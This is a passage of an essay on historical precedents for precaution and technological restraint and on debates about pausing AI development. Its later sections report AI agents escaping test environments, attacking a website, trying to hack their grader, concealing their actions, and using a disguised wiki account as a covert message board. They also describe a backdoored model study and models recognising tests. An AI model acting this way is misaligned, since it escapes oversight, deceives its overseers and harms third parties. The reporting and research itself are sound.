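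All 14 hazards in the book were real, so it can show how governments ignored correct warnings, but not how often warnings are correct. The histories would be the same whether the editors had picked them from 20 warnings or from 2,000.

The editors saw this gap and invited industry representatives to submit precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 alleged false alarms from a literature search and interviews with people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. It accepted a case only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

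| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

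Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers, and that fear of them should not deter governments from justified precautions. The review's most secure finding is that writers who accused regulators of overreacting had counted real dangers as false alarms, including global warming, ozone loss, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. One of these writers, Wildavsky, the advocate of trial and error, listed both acid rain and global warming in 1995.

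The count does not give a rate of false alarms, because that would require a list of all precautions, not only the disputed ones. Even within this list, the rate depends on how one treats the unsettled cases. Four false alarms out of all 88 cases is under 5%. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms gives four out of 32, or 12.5%. If governments had acted in all the unsettled cases and half of those risks turned out not to exist, the rate would be 20 out of 64, or 31%.

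When Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the classification in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria could label even non-existent risks as real. For example, regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions could be treated as true values, and statistical associations as causes. This criticism is serious because calling something a false alarm required high confidence that there was no harm, while calling it a real risk required only a hazard and some exposure to it. The list of real risks includes the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which the FDA regards as generally safe.

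*The perils of precaution*, by the Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, objects that the definition leaves out scares that did not lead to regulation. Its main example is the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led some parents to leave their children unprotected against measles. The group wrongly reports that the review treats this question as open. Leaving the case out makes sense in a study of regulation, but it understates the harm that false alarms do. The definition would also exclude the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, because scientists called it themselves. That pause is not among the 88 cases, so the list is clearly incomplete.

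The four accepted cases also provide little evidence about halting a technology. Only two involved holding back a product. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and were slow to allow food irradiation. In the other two, the government promoted an activity instead of restricting one. It encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a plant disease returned, and tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976.

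### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts collected a different kind of case, in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but did so slowly or not at all. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. The first is about geoengineering. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet climate scientists and activists discouraged even research on it. The second is about nuclear power, which some countries banned and others regulated heavily. The third is about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics committees rarely allow them.

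Korzekwa thinks that social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially when regulations backed them. Scientists were especially influential early on. Few of them published on geoengineering until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen argued for studying it. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. Korzekwa also describes a vicious circle in which opponents objected to small geoengineering experiments because nobody had shown the technique to be safe, although showing that would have required experiments.

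In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger uses these cases to respond to some writers' claim that a long halt to AI development would end in disaster or require a worldwide police state. Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have expected if told that no nuclear power station started from then on in the United States would be completed until 2023. That person might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. In fact, regulation made new stations uneconomic, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

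Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, the work usually does not move elsewhere, because other countries lack the right mix of skills, money and institutions. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop it from spreading. Heninger adds that most of the evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, with much less for a pause of 1,000 years.

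This is a good answer to the claim that a long halt must lead to collapse or tyranny, but it does not show how likely a halt is to last. Some of the supporting examples are also wrong. Heninger lists atomic gardening, which uses radiation to create new plant varieties, and construction with nuclear explosives as technologies that nobody developed. But breeders have used radiation to produce thousands of crop varieties, and the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes.

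The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has searched more widely for precedents. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. It reports a surprising number of cases in which people delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies that many had thought inevitable. Maas has described a list of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many need much more investigation.

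### The missing cases

Maas's list helps correct a bias in the critics' argument. Aircraft, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are famous because people built them, while few people remember a weapon or a drug that was abandoned on paper. Suppose developers considered 200 promising but dangerous technologies and built half of them. If historians remember 90% of those that were built and 10% of the rest, their list will contain 90 built technologies and 10 abandoned ones. Anyone who relied on that list would conclude that developers go ahead 90% of the time, when they actually did so half the time.

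A list of abandoned technologies can also be biased. People drop most ideas because they don't work or cost too much, and a researcher looking for restraint may mistake a commercial failure for a decision about safety. The two are hard to separate in the case of American nuclear power. Heninger attributes its decline to regulation. Hansen and Tickner point out that by September 1974, power companies had delayed by at least a year 57 of the 191 stations they were building or planning. Fourteen months later, still more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, they had deferred 122. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow money for construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Regulation also raised costs, so both explanations are probably partly right.

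Even a perfect list of abandoned technologies would not show what makes restraint work. Researchers would also have to compare each case with a similar one in which people went ahead. If 80% of successful halts and 80% of failed ones involved a small research community, the community's size would not explain why some succeeded.

### What survivors cannot see

The missing cases also include any catastrophe that would have left nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let *P* be the probability that a certain kind of catastrophe happened in the past, and *Q* the probability that observers would exist today if it had. Among worlds that contain observers, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

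*PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Observers who treated their own past as a fair sample would think the catastrophe is more than five times rarer than it is. If *Q* is 100%, there is no distortion.

In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the cosmic-ray argument for colliders in a way that avoids this problem for disasters that would destroy a planet without human help. If such disasters were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before one reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they happen less often than about once in a billion years. No similar method is available for new technologies, because there is no population of older civilisations to compare with ours.

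Some philosophers reject the idea of an anthropic shadow. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that estimates from the historical record are not biased by the fact that nobody could have discovered a catastrophe that ended all life. Even if the effect exists, it is irrelevant to most technological precedents. No air crash or bad medicine could have left nobody to record it, so the effect would not bias the records of aviation and medicine. It could matter for the first nuclear explosion, or for any other test that might have killed everyone.

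A record can also be too short to be reassuring, whether or not survivorship biases it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the statistical rule of three, we can be 95% confident from those 81 years only that the yearly chance of such use was below about 3.7%. If the chance had been 2% every year, the probability of going 81 years without such use would still have been about one in five.

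### Good outcomes, bad decisions and inevitability

A developer who takes a 10% risk of disaster will usually avoid it, and people will then remember the decision as sound. Conversely, the decision to start the swine flu programme now looks foolish but was defensible when officials made it.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. Every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, and the 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. If vaccination could have prevented a repeat of 1968, the money would have been worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. But the virus did not come back. Officials stopped the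 programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among those who had received the vaccine. Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong.

The better criticism is that officials neglected the option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. One adviser proposed this, and it would have kept the choice open in the way Arrow and Fisher recommended. The minutes suggest the committee never really discussed it. Distributing the vaccine might have taken too long once people were falling ill, but officials could have weighed that risk in March 1976, without knowing how things would turn out.

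Arguments from history also often assume that people had to do what they did. The Comet flew before anyone understood its weakness, but engineers could have found it with a water-tank test. Some predictions that a technology must spread have also failed. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

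Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that such a belief has real consequences when influential people hold it, whether or not technology drives history. If every developer expects a rival to go ahead, each has a reason to go first, and the technology later looks as if nobody could have stopped it.

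### Precedents for restraint under the same tests

Advocates of a pause face the same problems when they cite successful halts. In many of their cases, few people wanted the technology, or the halt covered only part of it.

| Case | Evidence of restraint | Why it is a weaker precedent than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Companies started almost no new stations for decades | Existing reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity |
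| Geoengineering | Opponents stopped outdoor experiments | Warming has not yet become costly enough to make deployment urgent, and research on paper has grown |
| Human challenge trials | No COVID-19 trial took place until several vaccines had been approved | Researchers ran at least 60 such trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018 |
| Biological weapons | A treaty bans them, and no country openly has a programme | The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept developing them |
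| Cloning the best soldiers | Nobody has done it | An army would wait about 20 years for an uncertain benefit |

Korzekwa mainly doubts that the developers of these technologies would have captured much of their value. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect much of that. Earlier vaccines would have saved thousands of lives but might not have earned Pfizer or Moderna more money. The financial incentive that people actually resisted may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Their restraint still needs explaining, since Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

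Secret violations, such as the Soviet programme, are a further source of bias. They make a halt look successful until somebody discovers them, and some may never be discovered. A halt still in force may also fail later. In 2025, a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor geoengineering experiments, two years after AI Impacts had counted the field as an example of restraint.

Even a halt that lasts may be a mistake. Korzekwa is impressed by the power of regulators but thinks the public is "gravely mistaken" to support current nuclear safety rules.

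### How the choice of analogy decides the answer

Many people who write about AI policy draw lessons from the history of one technology instead of counting cases. Vermeer compares AI with four technologies and reaches a different recommendation from each.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
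| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Physical items that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lesson for similar kinds of AI | Create an international agency | Leave most rules to private bodies | Do not rely on controlling software | Build shared norms through trusted scientific bodies |

If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, Vermeer recommends something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. If it poses little risk, the internet is the better model. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should learn from genetic engineering and be wary of repeating their failed attempt to restrict encryption. The analogies do not settle how dangerous AI is or how easy it is to control, because those questions have to be answered before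 anyone can tell which analogy applies.

The selection of technologies also limits the possible conclusions. Vermeer picked these four mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. They don't include aircraft or medicines, the two industries in which governments most clearly demand evidence of safety before sale. The table also shows no military use for genetic engineering, because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Including those weapons would make genetic engineering look more like nuclear technology and strengthen the case for an international agency.

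Even a single analogy can support very different policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an international monopoly over the most dangerous technology, as American officials did for atomic energy in 1946. Others want rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, an idea adapted from mutual assured destruction. A third group draws on the safety rules for nuclear power stations and wants developers to show that risks stay below a set level.

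Critics often object that AI is too unlike nuclear technology for nuclear precedents to help, since AI is software with uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, draw attention to policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of analogies as a source of ideas, but it does not show that a policy would work. The review was also likely to find analogies useful, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. A writer who studied nuclear history and concluded that it held no lessons for AI would probably have been excluded.

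Hatz acknowledges that history doesn't directly show what would have happened otherwise, and that nuclear technology is a single case. Vermeer quotes Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". We can do somewhat better by asking why a policy worked in the original case. Nuclear inspectors can check a country's promises because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and possible to measure. A proposal to inspect AI in the same way is as strong as the evidence that AI depends on something equally scarce and measurable, and other similarities between AI and a bomb don't strengthen it.

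## How the precedents apply to advanced AI

Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of three rival AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower AI development. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that they were responding to the prospect that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. Among people who agree that AI is moving too fast, some want developers to stop until they can justify confidence in the next systems, while others want them to build more slowly and learn about safety as they go.

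### A ban until there is confidence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely" and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed.

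This ban covers less than the 2023 letter did, since developers could keep making other kinds of AI, but it would be harder to lift. It has no time limit, and nobody has specified how broad the consensus must be. The 2015 statement on editing human embryos has the same weakness. Read literally, the requirement for a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely" also comes close to demanding certainty.

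Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described a softer standard in a late 2025 debate reproduced in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A company would have to persuade independent experts that the harms from its system were small enough to accept. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. Earlier that year, he had urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, as physicists had calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air. He named this chance the Compton constant and estimated it at about 90%.

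The Los Alamos calculation is more trustworthy than Tegmark's, because the physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to put a pessimistic limit on each reaction. Tegmark's figure followed work with students on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, and nobody knows how far those results apply to a superintelligence. Asking companies for such a figure is still useful, because they would have to publish their assumptions, which critics could then challenge.

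Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a precautionary pause in the full sense. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades of research. Governments would first build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to stop AI development on demand, which they could use or leave unused. More recently, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. (Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend.)

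### Ball's case for building first

Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objected that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any workable definition would also forbid systems people want, such as one that solves the unsolved problems in mathematics and speeds up the rest of science. Tegmark replied that the law could instead list unacceptable harms and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. Ball expected such a list to grow, because AI would threaten many established businesses and professions, and they could use a licensing agency to block it, for example by having job losses added to the list.

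Ball's second objection matters most for the historical argument. He said nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it, so researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a "constrained setting". Under a ban, he argued, only an approved group could do this, and that group would have a dangerous monopoly. In his account, America usually lets companies build a technology, courts deal with the first harms through lawsuits, and governments write standards once people have experience with it. He expected standards for AI to develop over a decade or more, perhaps after superintelligence arrives.

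The first half of this argument supports contained experiments, of the kind recommended at Asilomar, more than open release. If researchers must study a dangerous system under constraints, the constraints have to work before anyone knows what the system will do.

Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes had served people well with fire and cars, but said it becomes a bad strategy once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many. Ball conceded that a company whose AI helped someone start a pandemic might owe $100 trillion, and that a lawsuit would bankrupt it without compensating the victims. But he disputed how likely such a catastrophe is. When the host asked for his estimate of the chance of doom, Ball gave 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made it up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. Even that figure implies about 800,000 expected deaths if doom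 means that everyone dies. The reactor standard that Tegmark cited allows the same one-in-10,000 risk every year, so it would be far too lax for a technology that could kill everyone.

Ball has also changed his mind in response to evidence. In early 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on extreme cyber and biological risks, because he doubted that the next models would be so dangerous. He said he would reconsider if a model showed deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI released such a model, o1, that autumn, and Ball later supported a narrower law. Stating in advance what evidence would change one's mind is a good practice that few people in this debate follow, and it worked here because the evidence arrived before any harm occurred.

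Some developers share Ball's view of how people learn. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, in which a company releases gradually stronger systems, watches how people use and misuse each one, and corrects the problems before releasing the next. Learning by use in this way requires enough time between releases. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Iterative deployment becomes much harder if defenders are still coping with Mythos when somebody publishes an equivalent that anyone can download. A company can correct or withdraw a model it runs as a service, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

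### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

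This is the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, calls it "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and argues that anyone who admits that human survival might depend on slowing down needs a plan for that case. People with different aims can accept this. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the RAND Corporation also advises the United States to spend money now to keep its options open, partly to secure an advantage over other countries.

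Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the employees' statement and has since written the most detailed case for slowing down without stopping. A month before it appeared, he had compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and proposed that governments regulate it much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block a release. He added that the strongest systems might soon be more like nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

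In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

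In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. But he proposed a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to create better AI models. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors.

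Amodei accepts that the risk can't be zero but thinks the right choices can make it "very small". Like the 2023 letter he rejected, this sets a bounded-risk standard without specifying the bound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that the risk can be made very small instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence.

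Amodei compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic with its permission, for a fraction of the pay, may hope for a job there. Amodei's November proposal would answer part of this criticism by making evaluators compulsory at every leading company. But evaluators could still be tempted by the prospect of a job, and AI safety would be largely controlled by people close to the work, as was the safety of the first atomic bomb and of recombinant DNA.

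### Would a pause in 2023 have taught anything?

In the September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently by themselves or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying the dangers of advanced AI with them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

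There is evidence that safety researchers can learn more from stronger models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, described training o3, a reasoning model, to avoid covert actions such as hiding mistakes or secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The experiment required a model that was able to plan a deception. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which probably explains some of the improvement. A stronger model can therefore be both more informative to study and harder to monitor.

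The incidents of 2026 taught researchers things they could not have learned from chatbots. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a contained test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. According to Martin, they also concealed their actions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major escapes by early September. In another, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks, and posed as its administrator by replacing one letter of the administrator's username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In the third, during model testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities. Moody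 objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word suggests human motives and hides the question of who was responsible for containing them.

Even so, researchers could learn more from the earlier models than the bacteria comparison suggests. In January 2024, Anthropic's own researchers published an experiment with models from roughly the generation at which the pause would have stopped development. They trained the models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, and one method made the models better at hiding it. This useful finding about whether developers can trust safety training did not require a stronger model.

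People could also have used the time for things other than studying models. The 2023 letter asked for shared safety protocols, independent audits and better governance, and Amodei is now asking for much the same. Companies could have improved their security against theft, and governments could have started to track AI chips while there were fewer of them. Amodei partly answers this in the June essay by arguing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks and imposed pointless rules. That is a reason to avoid detailed rules for the models, but a much weaker reason to avoid audits and chip registers. A six-month halt would probably have taught little about agents that conceal their actions, but it might still have left governments better prepared for them.

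The other difficulty is that the models may become informative only shortly before they become dangerous. Amodei himself feared in September that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On that estimate, the time between the first alarming incident and the first very costly one may be about a year. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a plan to stop when the danger is close to driving towards a cliff and braking at the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. If a company waits, thieves could also steal a nearly dangerous model and finish it themselves.

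### Theory, containment, accidents and trials

Earlier technologies became safe, or at least acceptable, through calculation, containment, survivable accidents or trials. How much of this applies to AI depends on the kind of AI. Tegmark distinguishes controllable tools from superintelligence. He supports tools such as driverless cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and thinks people can regulate them in the ordinary way.

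| What earlier cases relied on | Narrow systems, such as driverless cars | General agents that may work around their operators' controls |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted theory | Less important, because tests can measure the risk | Nobody has one |
| Containment | A safety driver, a few mapped streets | Agents have already escaped from test environments |
| Survivable accidents | Each crash harms a few people | True so far, but the possible damage grows with capability |
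| A stable product to test | Roughly, if the software changes gradually | Companies replace models within months, and a model may behave differently in tests |

Westover writes that nobody knows, even in principle, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and might end up approving dangerous models. Ball made a related point about aircraft. Regulators ask for evidence about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. A large AI model has no such parts. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so engineers can't measure the failure rate of each piece and combine the results.

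Containment is harder for software than it was for bacteria. Biologists could weaken a strain until it died outside the laboratory, but a copied AI model works on any suitable hardware. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival country that all of them have been deleted. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, because controlling it afterwards may be too difficult. This argument supports requiring confidence in a model's safety unusually early, before it is trained. It also counts against Bostrom's proposal to move quickly to AGI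 and pause there.

The Hugging Face attack resembles a useful accident in aviation. Nobody was hurt, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published what they found. But a plane crash is hard to hide, while a company that finds an embarrassing failure on its own computers can often keep it private. Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months before disclosing it. Unless the law requires prompt reports, other companies may repeat mistakes they never heard about.

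Drug regulators test a substance that stays the same after approval, and aircraft certifiers rely on decades of experience with similar aircraft. As Leicht points out, AI companies may replace a model in less time than a legislature takes to pass a bill, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked. Amodei's plan for an agency like the FAA would therefore copy the procedure without the long record that, according to Downer, makes it reliable. Approval before release would also come too late for some harms, since at least two of the three escapes happened during testing. For general agents, the checks have to start inside the company, before anyone outside can use the model.

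### Whether companies are slowing down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

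Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a pause, think that this delay will hardly matter for safety on its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. His colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

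| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; of nearly all office work: about 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; of nearly all office work: 3.5–5 months |
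| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power | Runaway acceleration of AI progress: about a year |

These estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development, and the second and third assume that companies keep waiting throughout that period. Even if the estimates are several times too low, delaying a single training run does little to slow AI development. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay may erase a good part of a company's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The delay could also be worth more than 2 to 3 days if Anthropic does become harder to steal from in the meantime.

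The companies have strong reasons not to go further alone. Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. AI shares fell after the September announcements, and Anthropic sold shares to the public less than two weeks before disclosing the delay.

The public seems more willing to wait. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the organisers of the 2025 statement reported that 64% of Americans agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. The poll deserves some caution because it was run by campaigners and respondents did not have to give up anything. Still, the gap is wide enough that different wording would probably not reverse it.

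Some people object that a pause might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that investors would lose interest, that restarting would be difficult, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it very unlikely that people would forget about something so valuable, and considers the harm from too much regulation tiny next to the harm from too little. American nuclear power gives wolajacy some support, since construction stalled for decades. But a 50-year delay is different from never building superintelligence, and how the two harms compare depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is.

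### Rivalry with China

Amodei's main practical objection to a pause is that China would continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones, so slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to imitate and less to steal. The US would then lose less of its lead by slowing down alone for a while. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so a lasting halt would need an agreement with China.

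In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long an agreement between two countries to pause AI development could last. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. It has fewer of these left to borrow as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to draw level with a leader that had stopped. During a pause, each country has to worry that the other will secretly continue. The less time a country would have to respond to cheating, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter it. Both countries also keep installing chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could advance. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up.

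In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile once that time falls to about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would by itself extend the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much as assumed, neither side would join. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years, far longer than any of these.

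The exact months mean little, because Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The reason the agreement weakens is more useful. The number of chips keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited new chips should last longer.

Barnett looks at what governments would need to enforce a halt. They would prohibit training runs above a certain size, move AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track the production of new chips. Inspectors could count advanced chips as nuclear inspectors counted uranium and plutonium, because the chips are scarce and a few factories make nearly all of them. But better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, according to estimates Barnett cites. A model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take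 100 in a little over six years at the lower rate, or in less than two years at the higher rate. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of chips small enough to hide in an ordinary building.

A lasting halt would therefore also have to restrict some research, which is harder to inspect than a data centre. Carlsmith considers this difficulty one of the main obstacles, and worries that an international system strong enough to overcome it would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Barnett compares the inspections to those that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted at their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. World leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today, but in September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

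Barnett does not expect a clear warning before governments lose the ability to stop AI development. Governments can recover from some setbacks, such as a country's refusal to allow inspections, but nobody can take back a published model or a more efficient training method. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips and companies' AI capabilities now, whether or not they later decide on a halt. Tracking would cost far less than a pause, and a government that waits until the danger is obvious may no longer be able to locate enough of the chips.
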